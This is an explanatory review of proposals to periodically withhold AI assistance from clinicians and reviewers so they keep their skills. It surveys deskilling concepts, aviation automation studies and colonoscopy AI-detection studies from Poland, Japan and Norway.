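# Periodically withholding AI assistance from clinicians, analysts and reviewers of AI output

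## What does it mean to withhold AI periodically, and why do it?

Withholding AI periodically means taking an AI aid away from a professional at intervals, so that they continue to do part of the work alone. Four endoscopy centres in Poland began doing this with colonoscopies at the end of 2021. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel, looks for adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) and removes any they find. The centres had just installed computer-aided detection (CADe), software that marks suspected growths on the live video. They were taking part in ACCEPT, a randomised trial of such software in cancer screening, and were not withholding it to maintain doctors' skills. Whether a patient's colonoscopy used CADe depended on the date. The processor switched on automatically on "AI days" and off on "non-AI days", when the same doctors worked without it.

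The trial was meant to show what the software does for patients, but its non-AI days also produced a record of how the doctors performed without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) analyzed that record in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. After the software arrived, the doctors found an adenoma in a smaller share of their unaided colonoscopies than before, even though nearly half of the colonoscopies counted in the later period were unaided. If the software caused the drop, which is uncertain, then many AI-off days were not enough to prevent it. These data can't show whether those days made the drop smaller, because no comparison group worked with the software every day.

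People now propose deliberately withholding AI at intervals from clinicians, analysts and reviewers of AI output, as the Polish centres did incidentally because of their trial's design. The idea is older than medical AI. It comes from automation research in which experimenters temporarily returned a task to the human, and from pilots' habit of flying by hand in good weather. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) proposes that medicine copy the pilots' habit. In a survey of US health-care workers reported by Scientific American, 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Such fears are weak evidence that skills are declining, and no evidence that withholding AI would preserve them.

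### Deskilling and its relatives

*AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025), a review of the medical literature, defines *deskilling* as the decline of skills a person already had because they practise them less. For example, an endoscopist has deskilled if they used to spot flat, pale growths but, after two years of working with a detector, miss them whenever it is off.

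"Deskilling" has an older meaning, which Natali and colleagues trace to Braverman's work of 1974: breaking a job into standard pieces so that it takes less expertise. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026) opens with a definition of this kind before moving on to the newer meaning, in which people lose skill. A job can need less skill while the people doing it keep all the skill they had, and unaided practice only makes sense as a remedy when people themselves lose skill. Natali and colleagues also sort deskilling by what is lost: technical skill, decision-making, dealings with patients, moral judgement or the ability to interpret signs. A day without a polyp detector exercises technical skill most directly and has little obvious bearing on how a doctor explains a risk, for example.

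A person can also never gain a skill in the first place. Natali and colleagues call this "upskilling inhibition", but the more common term is *never-skilling*. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) defines it as failure to develop essential competencies. For example, a trainee who does her first few hundred colonoscopies with the detector on might never learn to search the bowel wall systematically. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares this to learning to drive with the autopilot always on.

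"Upskilling inhibition" is a little wider, since it also covers a qualified doctor who stops improving. One participant in an interview study that Natali and colleagues describe objected to AI's reducing the caseload for just this reason: expertise comes from the number and difficulty of the cases one handles, and years in the job don't supply it. Nor is never-skilling only a trainee's problem. As *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) points out, a clinician with long general experience may meet a particular illness as a near-beginner. (Some never-skilling may be perfectly fine. The physician Grover thinks it inefficient to insist on manual performance where a safe, regulated, automated alternative exists.)

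*Mis-skilling* is learning the AI's errors as if they were correct practice. Suppose a detector keeps marking a certain kind of harmless fold, and a trainee concludes that such folds are suspicious and starts taking samples from them. Time without the AI will not correct this by itself, because she will keep applying the wrong rule in unaided sessions unless somebody tells her the right answer afterwards.

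Those words describe what a person is able to do, whereas *automation bias* and *complacency* describe what the person does while the aid is running. Even a highly skilled person is capable of both. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. In a 2003 study by Tsai and colleagues, cited by Natali and colleagues, hospital residents read electrocardiograms less accurately when a computer had annotated them wrongly, even though the residents could see the tracing themselves. Complacency is checking a system less closely because it is usually right. An engineer who has approved fifty AI-written code changes without finding a fault, and who skims the fifty-first while answering messages, is complacent. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), links complacency to this kind of divided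 attention, in which manual tasks compete with the automated one.

How these problems cause one another is unsettled. Natali and colleagues found that some papers treat over-reliance on AI as the cause of deskilling and others as a result. Withholding AI gives people unaided practice, which should make them defer to AI less if they defer because they can no longer judge for themselves. But practice may change nothing if they defer because they are busy and the AI is nearly always right.

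The literature on this topic has more definitions than measurements. The 22 papers in Natali and colleagues' systematic review are interview studies, reviews, essays and opinion pieces. The reviewers criticize the field for conflating loss of skill with failure to gain it, and for having no clear metric for either. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence on whether clinicians keep their skills after exposure to AI.

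### Aided and unaided performance

*Aided performance* is how well the person and the AI do the task together, and *unaided performance* is how well the person does it with the AI switched off. Either can improve while the other gets worse.

Take 100 patients who each have an adenoma. When the detector arrives it marks the adenoma in 80 of them, and the endoscopist accepts every correct mark. In the other 20 patients she is on her own, and she finds the adenoma in 12. Two years later she has lost some skill, but the manufacturer has improved the software, which now marks 90. Of the remaining 10 she finds 4. (Assume that the unmarked adenomas are no harder to see than they used to be.)

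| Out of 100 patients with an adenoma | When the detector arrives | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Detector marks | 80 | 90 |
| Endoscopist finds among the unmarked | 12 of 20 | 4 of 10 |
| Aided performance | 92 | 94 |
| Unaided performance (detector off) | 70 | 60 |

A unit that counts only what its doctors find with the detector on will see detection rise from 92 to 94 of every 100 patients with adenomas. With the detector off, the same endoscopist now misses adenomas in 40 of them, up from 30. If she still found 60 per cent of what the software leaves unmarked, the aided figure would be 96. Her lost skill therefore means that she misses adenomas in two more patients per hundred when the software is running and ten more when it is down. How much this matters depends on how often the software is down and what else could fill the gap.

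*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities in real patients. Thirteen endoscopists in Norway worked without an AI detector, then with one, then without one again. The less experienced doctors found polyps in more of their patients while they had the detector. After it was removed, neither their detection rate nor that of their experienced colleagues differed significantly from where it had started. A fall like the one in the table is possible, but a unit would have to measure unaided performance to know whether it had one.

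### Three purposes

Switching the aid off can serve at least three ends, and proposals do not always make clear which one they are after.

One reason is to keep people able to work when the AI is unavailable. The network may fail, the supplier may withdraw the product, or a doctor may take a shift at a hospital that never bought it. The relevant measure is unaided performance, the 70 or the 60 in the table. Smith and Baumann, whose review Natali and colleagues quote, describe how manual skills degrade from lack of use, making staff worse at detecting and handling situations in which automation is "degraded or unavailable".

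Another purpose is to keep people able to catch the AI's errors while it is running (the table row with 12 of 20 and 4 of 10). Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers that a large language model gave to clinical scenarios. Ong and colleagues explain that such errors are harder to anticipate than those of older automation. An automatic landing system has stated limits, such as a maximum crosswind, beyond which pilots may not use it, whereas a language model can be wrong in the same fluent, confident prose in which it is right. Unaided skill is presumably necessary for catching such errors, since a doctor who cannot read an electrocardiogram cannot tell that the software has misread it. But skill is not enough, because the doctor also has to look at the tracing and trust her own reading over the software's when the two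 disagree.

The remaining purpose is to find out what a person can do without AI. Ong and colleagues say that nobody can assess deskilling without measurements, and that medicine rarely measures doctors' skills after they pass their specialty exams. One of the few exceptions they give is the British screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which regularly tests its human graders. Cases done without AI would provide a baseline for detecting drift in the clinician or the software. Measuring a skill does little to maintain it, though, because a yearly test of twenty cases gives the doctor only twenty cases of practice.

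### The main forms, and what each leaves out

Ong and colleagues suggest several of the following arrangements for clinicians, and El Tarhouny and Farghaly want hospitals to schedule sessions in which trainees work without digital aids. Both articles present arguments for these arrangements, but neither reports a trial of them.

- In an *AI-off session*, people do real work for a scheduled period with the aid switched off, as on the Polish non-AI days.
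- A *quota* sets a minimum number or share of cases that each person must handle unaided.
- A *surprise break* takes the aid away without notice, to see whether staff can carry on safely.
- In an *unaided first read*, the person records a judgement on a case before the AI's output for that case appears.
- *Archived cases* are past cases with known answers, on which people can practise or sit a test at no risk to a patient or client.
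- In a *simulated failure*, trainers stage a scenario in which the AI goes wrong.
- A *competence gate* keeps the tool from trainees until they reach a set standard without it.
- A *seeded error* is a known mistake that someone plants in the material under review, to test whether the reviewer finds it (the AI can stay on, so this is withholding only in a loose sense).

A scheme from this list can serve one purpose well and another badly. AI-off sessions give people practice in working alone and measure how well they do it, but with no AI output to review, they give no practice in disagreeing with it. An endoscopist who works without the detector every Tuesday could stay good at spotting lesions herself and still, on Wednesday, pay less attention to areas the detector hasn't marked. Seeded errors give practice in disagreeing with the AI but not in working without it. An auditor who gets good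 at spotting mistakes planted in AI-drafted memos has not shown that he could draft one himself when the system is down.

Surprise breaks probably give the more accurate measurement, since nobody can prepare for them, but an employer who uses them rarely is testing staff while giving them almost no practice. The unaided first read, in which the reader sees the AI's output only after making her own decision, looks like the best compromise in theory. Natali and colleagues cite Carter and colleagues, who suggested in 2020 that breast-cancer readers could avoid deskilling this way. It records an independent judgement on every case and gives the reader something to compare with the AI's answer. However, a reader who knows that a second opinion is coming may try less hard, in which case the record understates what she could do alone and the practice is less useful than it seems. The method also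 fits some work poorly. During a colonoscopy, the detector's marks appear while the doctor is still looking, so she never completes an unaided first read. She can practise recognising adenomas on archived videos instead, but someone else steered the camera, and a large part of finding an adenoma is getting it into view.

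## What have studies of pilots and system monitors found?

The most direct evidence that a spell of manual work helps people who supervise a machine comes from a flight simulation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, wanted to know whether people who had stopped noticing a machine's failures would start noticing them again after briefly doing its job themselves. ("Adaptive task allocation" means moving a task between person and machine while the work is going on, whereas most designs settle in advance who does it.)

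### Ten minutes of manual control

Each participant had three jobs at once: keeping a moving marker on target, managing the fuel, and checking the engine readings for malfunctions. They did the first two by hand throughout. A computer also monitored the engines, but it sometimes missed malfunctions, which participants then had to catch.

The experiment ran for three 30-minute sessions. After 40 minutes with the automation, everyone in one group took over the engine watch from the computer for ten minutes and then handed it back. In another group, only people who had caught too few failures by then took over. In the comparison groups, the engine watch stayed automated for the full 90 minutes. All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. Afterwards, both groups with a manual period caught significantly more than the comparison groups did.

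The size of the effect is clearest in an experiment of the same design that the team had described three years earlier in a US Navy report, *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*, edited by Morrison (1993). The 18 participants, none of them pilots, caught about 35 per cent of the computer's failures before the manual period. After it, the two groups eligible for manual control caught an average of about 62 per cent. Another chapter, on what looks like the same experiment, reports that they caught 60 per cent in the first ten minutes after automation resumed, against roughly 30 per cent for people whose engine monitoring had stayed automated. The gap narrowed over the rest of the experiment.

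In an earlier study by the same team, people caught over 75 per cent of malfunctions when they monitored the engines unaided, but only about 32 per cent of those the computer missed when it was monitoring. The drop appeared after about 20 minutes, which is too soon for anyone to have forgotten how to read a gauge, so these people had become complacent. The ten minutes of manual monitoring made them attentive again. This supports withholding automation as a remedy for inattention, but a 90-minute experiment is much too short to test the effect on deskilling. The researchers in Morrison's report listed the maintenance of skill among the hoped-for benefits of adaptive automation and said that such proposals "remain mere claims". A later review for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, notes that researchers still see adaptive automation as a promising remedy for both fading manual skills and complacency.

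Pilots did better than non-pilots but showed the same pattern. Eight experienced pilots caught about 70 per cent of malfunctions by hand and about 55 per cent of those the automation missed. A ten-minute manual period raised pilots' detection rate too. Non-pilots who were given two manual periods stayed above their starting detection rate after each one. The researchers inferred from this that a designer could choose a target detection rate and hand the task back as often as needed to maintain it.

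I would not put much weight on that inference.

The original experiment had 18 participants in three groups, or about six per group if the groups were equal. No group had a different kind of interruption at the 40-minute mark, so any change might have made people just as alert. At least one study has also failed to replicate the finding. In *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) gave four groups a return to manual control halfway through and compared them with a fifth group that had none. Mouloua, who had worked on the original experiment, was one of the researchers. With 60 participants, they found no significant effect of the manual period. One null result with a small comparison group doesn't refute the original, but it suggests that the jump from 35 to 62 per cent may overstate the effect.

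Timing seems to matter as well. A study in *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1998) put 24 pilots through an hour of simulated flight that was hard at the start and end and easy in the middle. One group monitored the engines manually for ten minutes during the easy phase and had help with tracking during the hard phases. They caught more automation failures than a group with neither intervention, and the advantage lasted into the final 20 minutes. Another group, which monitored the engines manually when busy and had tracking help when not, did no better than the pilots with neither. The manual period may explain only part of the successful group's advantage, because tracking help in the final phase also left them more attention for the engines. The study therefore doesn't establish that people should lose their aid only in quiet periods.

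Switching frequently between manual and automated control can itself worsen performance. In one experiment in Morrison's report, participants could hand the tracking task to a computer for two minutes at a time, and their performance got worse as the number of switches rose. Performance did not decline this way in another experiment, which used ten-minute periods.

### Which flying skills survive automation

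In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested working airline pilots to find out whether skills fade over a career. Sixteen Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a full simulator at a NASA research centre. A copilot cooperating with the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but never pointed out a problem.

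To test hand-flying, the researchers had the pilots follow a programmed route on autopilot, by hand with a flight director (a display showing which control movements to make), and by hand using only the basic instruments. On the arrival, the pilots strayed more than 10 knots from 4 of 48 assigned speeds on autopilot, 11 of 48 with the flight director and 7 of 48 on basic instruments. These differences were not statistically significant. The only significant difference was in the missed approach, the busy climb after an abandoned landing, where pilots missed 12 of 32 speeds in one of the hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other. Casner and colleagues judged these skills rusty but mostly intact, although only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all the aids off. A moderate decline could easily go undetected in a sample this small.

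The pilots did worse at the mental tasks of flying. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and moves it on to each next leg of the route, and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had learned to do this in their original training, but none still practised it. They could work the equipment, and 15 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next. Four failed to set the final approach course, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the permitted minimum and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot made no errors of this sort.

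The researchers then made instruments fail, having secretly disabled the system that normally warns of such failures.

| Fault | Remarked that something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Flew off target or into a stall warning | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Skewed heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Unreliable airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

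Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but their responses varied a great deal. All five pilots who failed to cross-check the lagging altimeter left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed reading was false, half the pilots set off the stall warning no more than twice before resolving the problem, and the other half set it off between four and thirteen times.

Every couple of minutes, an experimenter also asked the pilots what kind of thing they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts drifted away from the flight more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their skills if they follow along while the computer navigates, and lose them otherwise. The correlations are consistent with this, but they would also appear if some pilots were simply less attentive in general.

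Pilots who reported at least some airline training with puzzling instrument readings handled the faults no better than the other pilots, which complicates the case for practice as a remedy. The researchers guess that the training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't generalise. If they are right, a hospital that runs the same simulated AI failure every year may not prepare its clinicians for other failures.

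Casner and colleagues tested each pilot's skills on only one occasion, so they could not observe a decline directly. Their interpretation relies on a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots retained well-learned hand-eye skills but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of position and recognising abnormal situations. Unlike those pilots, an airline pilot using autopilot is still in the cockpit and can still think about the flight.

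### What regulators advise

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate, for example when workload is low. The alert is advice, separate from the recency rules that limit how long a pilot may go without flying. Many airlines let pilots switch systems off for practice.

The value of manual flying as practice depends on which systems the pilot switches off. Eleven of the 16 pilots in Casner's study said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on. The pilot then moves the controls by following the computer's guidance, and Casner and colleagues doubt that this keeps even instrument scanning sharp. It also gives no practice in navigation, which the flight management computer still handles. A pilot can therefore follow the advice to fly manually but mostly practice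 the skills that fade least. The same could happen to analysts who type their own reports but take the conclusions from an AI's summary.

The case for manual flying is sensible but rests on inference, because none of the studies above assigned some pilots to regular manual flying and others to none, then tested both groups months later. Ong and colleagues propose that medicine copy pilots' habits, but these studies did not measure how those habits affect skill.

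### Does this carry over to diagnosis and document review?

A doctor who signs an AI-drafted report, like a pilot using autopilot, is responsible for the output of a machine that is usually right. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a poor design choice, especially when society still holds them responsible for the result. The flying skills that looked weakest are also the ones most like office and clinical work. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work". Much diagnosis and contract checking, like flying, involves noticing that two pieces of information disagree and working out which to believe.

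The computer in the laboratory studies, however, failed often enough for researchers to calculate a detection rate for every ten minutes, while real cockpit automation seldom fails. Error rates for AI aids can fall anywhere in between, depending on the tool and the task. People who are able to do a task may still miss most of a machine's errors at it. That finding should hold at lower error rates, because the laboratory participants missed errors even when they were frequent, and rarer errors are unlikely to make anyone more watchful. The benefit of a period of manual work is harder to generalize. If a reviewer sees one serious AI error a week, a boost in attention that starts to fade within the hour will usually be gone before the error appears.

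Endoscopists and reviewers also get less feedback on their errors than pilots do. A pilot who strays 300 feet from the assigned altitude sets off an alert. An endoscopist who misses an adenoma gets no signal, and if a cancer develops, it may take years to appear. A reviewer who approves a memo containing a false figure may never find out. Working unaided in these jobs therefore gives people practice with little correction, which probably helps their skills less than the same number of hours of hand-flying helps a pilot's.

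Pilots can also rehearse failures in a simulator, where nobody is at risk. Document reviewers arguably have it easier, since they can practice on any old file with a known error and reuse it with almost no effort. Radiologists can do much the same with archived scans. Endoscopists can't practice moving the camera on archived videos. They also can't pick a safe time to work without the detector, as pilots can by checking the forecast before flying by hand, because they can't tell beforehand which patient has a growth that only the detector would catch.

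The studies differ most in their timescales. The laboratory effects came and went within 90 minutes, the pilots in the 1971 study lost cognitive skills over four months, and Casner's pilots had spent most of their careers in automated aircraft. These numbers can't be used to set a quota of unaided colonoscopies or contract reviews. The order in which skills fade might carry over, with well-practised scanning and hand control outlasting the ability to keep track of what is happening and diagnose problems. That is a reason to worry about document reviewers, because nearly all of their work depends on the skills that fade sooner. The prediction for endoscopists is unclear. Searching the bowel wall for growths resembles the instrument scanning that pilots retained, but deciding whether a faint patch is an adenoma is closer to the diagnosis they struggled with.

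## Did endoscopists get worse after using AI?

Endoscopists got worse after using AI in a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues. Two other studies, one by researchers at a hospital in Yokohama, Japan, and one at three clinics in Norway, found no decline. None of the three teams followed a comparison group of doctors who continued without AI over the same months, so it is hard to separate the software's effect from other changes.

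### What the adenoma detection rate measures

The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A hospital can measure each doctor's ADR, but it can't count the adenomas they miss because nobody knows how many a bowel contains. If two doctors see similar patients and one has a much lower ADR, that doctor is probably missing some adenomas. The measure is crude because a colonoscopy that finds one tiny adenoma counts the same as one that finds five large ones.

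Doctors take ADR seriously because patients whose endoscopist has a higher rate are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest that this is because ADR reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel wall. Someone who finds many small adenomas has probably looked behind the folds, where a dangerous one might also be. They add that if a detector mainly marks small growths already in view, the rate goes up without anybody looking more carefully, and the number of later cancers might not change.

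ADR also depends heavily on which patients a doctor sees. In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of unaided colonoscopies on people aged 60 or over and 14.8 per cent of those on younger people. The figures were 30.2 per cent for men and 22.6 per cent for women. A doctor's ADR can therefore change by several points when her mix of patients changes, even if her skill stays the same.

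### The Polish result

The four centres switched on their detectors between 25 November and 14 December 2021. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before with those from the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the switch to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The patients had symptoms, needed follow-up for earlier growths, or came for reasons that the records often omit. The comparison did not include people attending for routine screening.

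Nineteen doctors (16 physicians and three surgeons) performed the colonoscopies. Each had already done more than 2,000, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies (28.4 per cent). After it arrived, they did so in 145 of 648 unaided colonoscopies (22.4 per cent), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two sets of patients were comparable, the doctors missed adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. When adjusted for the patient's age, sex and alarm symptoms (such as bleeding), and for differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 per cent lower after the software arrived (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

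On AI days in the same months, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 colonoscopies, or 25.3 per cent. So they did no better with the detector than before they had it, and possibly a little worse (the adjusted odds ratio was 0.80, with an interval of 0.63 to 1.02). These figures fit two explanations. The doctors may have got worse, with the software making up about half of the loss, or fewer of that winter's patients may have had adenomas, which would have lowered the rate on days with and without AI.

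The fall was also very uneven across centres. In this table, each centre's later figures are the totals given by Budzyń and colleagues minus the earlier counts.

| Centre | Unaided ADR before AI | Unaided ADR after AI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
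| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |
| All | 28.4% (226 of 795) | 22.4% (145 of 648) | −6.0 |

Without Centre 3, the fall shrinks to 4.5 points and, on a simple test, is no longer statistically significant. The detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men, whose change could easily be chance. Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that AI affects female endoscopists more, but five doctors are too few to support that, and several of them may have worked at the centre with the biggest drop.

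Rates fell for most of the individual doctors and rose for only four. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist at Temple University, told GI & Hepatology News that his own rate might vary by 8 per cent or more by chance in such a small data set. That is a good reason to ignore the results for individual doctors, but a weaker objection to the combined result, because chance variation should partly cancel out across 19 people.

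It isn't clear whether the doctors were missing anything dangerous. They found about as many advanced adenomas (large ones, or ones that look closer to cancer under the microscope) as before, at 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. They found six cancers in the earlier period and eight in the later one. But the confidence interval for advanced adenomas extends 0.03 in either direction, about half the starting rate, so the study could have missed a serious decline.

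### The doctors never stopped working unaided

Budzyń and colleagues write of "continuous exposure" to AI, but 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies they counted after the detector's introduction, or 47 per cent, were unaided. That was only about 18 per cent fewer than the 795 before the introduction, and the doctors still averaged 34 unaided colonoscopies each in under three months.

The 18 per cent is a rough figure. It leaves out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, and if about half of those were unaided, counting them would eliminate the fall. On the other hand, it also leaves out screening colonoscopies, which the doctors did unaided until the software arrived. On any plausible count, the doctors still got regular practice.

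This makes disuse an unlikely explanation for the decline. The pilots whom Mengelkoch and colleagues tested in 1971 kept their well-learned hand-eye skills through four months without flying. It would be odd if endoscopists with decades of experience lost a fifth of their detection rate in three months while doing nearly half their colonoscopies without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also asked whether a true loss of skill could happen so fast, or whether the doctors were just changing their habits, in comments in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*. Habits can change in weeks, and a doctor who gets used to waiting for the detector's mark might search less actively when working without it.

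The alternation is just as much a problem for people who want to use AI-off sessions as a remedy. In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommended "deliberate AI-off practice" in routine work or simulation. They don't mention that the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half their routine colonoscopies without AI when their detection rate fell. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommended periodic AI-off sessions for trainees.

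Supporters of such sessions could fairly answer that the Polish non-AI days were not deliberate practice, because nothing in the trial's design gave the doctors a target or showed them what they had missed. Sessions with a target and some feedback might do better, but they would need their own evidence. The study also doesn't show whether the drop would have been larger if the doctors had not alternated between working with and without AI.

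### What else changed that winter

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the detectors arrived. The centres filled the free slots with diagnostic patients from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the detectors to 1,382 after. Osmani points out that a heavier workload could lower detection on its own, because busy doctors are more tired and have less time per patient.

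The obvious check is withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back out, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) considers this an important gap because hurried withdrawal could account for a lower ADR.

However, the workload may not have doubled. The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 colonoscopies to the earlier period. Such similar numbers would be a strange coincidence unless somebody collected about 200 records from each centre, and Budzyń and colleagues don't explain them. If the earlier figure is a sample, the near-doubling is partly an artefact, and the true fall in unaided work was larger than 18 per cent.

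Patients from the waiting lists may also have differed from those the centres saw in the autumn. The later group was slightly younger (median age 59 versus 62), with more men (45.4 per cent versus 38.0) and more sedation. Budzyń and colleagues argue that having more men and more sedation should have raised the ADR, making its fall more striking. They are right about men, but in their data endoscopists found adenomas hardly more often in sedated patients than in others, and a younger group should have a lower ADR.

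Statistical adjustment only partly corrects for this. The main model splits patients into only two age groups, divided at 60. It also sorts the reasons for the colonoscopy into alarm symptoms and everything else, and the second category includes 537 patients, more than a third of the total, whose reason is unknown. Zhou thinks some confounding probably remains. She also finds it unclear whether all the unaided patients in the later period were randomly assigned to that group.

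Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean. A centre that has an unusually good quarter by chance will tend to look worse in the next one, even if its doctors are just as skilled. This may be why Centres 1 and 3, which started highest, fell furthest. It explains the overall decline less well, because chance should also have pushed the low-scoring centres up, but Centres 2 and 4 both fell slightly.

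Other explanations are harder to check. The researchers compared autumn with winter, so any seasonal change would look like an effect of the software. The doctors also knew whether the detector was on, and they may have tried less hard on non-AI days if they came to think of them as the inferior half of a trial. Their unaided ADR would then drop with no loss of ability. The researchers never removed the detectors and retested the doctors later, so nobody knows whether the decline was permanent.

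### How the researchers answered their critics

When the paper came out, Budzyń and his co-author Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious by December 2025, when the journal printed three letters about the study. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues called their work hypothesis-generating and said the field needed good clinical trials to find out whether the effect was genuine.

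Van de Sande and colleagues suggested that the doctors might be reallocating their skill. Once a detector reliably spots growths, an endoscopist may put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this harmless as long as institutions preserve the skills people need when the AI is off or misleading. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish data don't show how well the doctors did those other tasks. And if doctors are putting less effort into spotting growths, patients examined without AI are more likely to have one missed, because no detector makes up for the reduced effort.

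Levartovsky and Kopylov were worried about sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues had left these out of their ADR to match the older studies linking ADR to cancer. Budzyń and colleagues replied that the decline could indeed be greater for these lesions, which take more mental effort to detect. They also agreed with a third correspondent, Lam, that AI's influence on less experienced endoscopists is an important question, but their study has no data on either point.

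They also stood by their argument that randomised trials may overstate the benefit of AI detectors. Doctors in those trials find more adenomas with the software than without it, but if using it makes the same doctors worse on their unaided cases, part of the apparent benefit comes from a weakened control group. In Poland, the detector seems to add about three percentage points to the detection rate if one compares AI days with non-AI days, but nothing if one compares AI days with the months before AI was introduced. Zhou objects that the argument is hard to support without checking whether the control-group doctors in each trial had already been using AI.

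### Three years in Yokohama

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covered a much longer period, using colonoscopies performed at Showa University Northern Yokohama Hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. The hospital had installed CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. After exclusions that included novices' cases and patients with known polyps, the researchers paired each patient from a CADe room with a similar patient from a room without it. That left 4,712 patients, half in each group. According to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists examined them.

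To follow performance over time, the researchers used cumulative summation (CUSUM), a running score of results against a target. In a simple version with a target of 25 per cent, each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to the score and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. The score of a doctor who is exactly on target stays level. If she finds adenomas in 30 of 100 patients, her score rises to +5, and if she finds them in 20, it falls to −5. The slope of the plotted score shows how well she is doing at that point, and a bend shows when her performance changed. Comparing two averages, as the Polish study did, would not show when the change happened.

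In colonoscopies without CADe, doctors who had started with an ADR of at least 25 per cent kept improving, while those who had started below 25 per cent neither improved nor declined significantly.

The journal published an editorial alongside it, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), whose writers call this the first robust evidence that long-term CADe use does not deskill endoscopists. That is too strong. Pedersen and colleagues, who ran the Norwegian study, point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve or decline for reasons unrelated to the software. If the Yokohama doctors would have improved anyway, some deskilling could show up only as slower improvement, and it would take a group of doctors with no CADe to reveal it. The editorial's writers acknowledge that this was a single hospital and that the study team included developers of the CADe system. (They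 also misreport the Polish study as finding the largest drop among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were highly experienced.)

The Yokohama study is relevant to withholding AI because its doctors worked both with and without CADe throughout the three years. The doctors in Poland also alternated, but their performance declined, while the Yokohama doctors' did not. Regular unaided work may have preserved the Yokohama doctors' skills, or CADe may never have threatened them. The study can't show which explanation is right because none of its doctors used CADe all the time.

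### More cancers in the rooms without AI

Henry and East also noticed that doctors in Yokohama had found more adenomas of 6 mm and over, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, in the rooms without CADe. They suggest that the software may distract endoscopists by drawing their attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. That would harm their performance with the software, even if their skill without it stayed intact.

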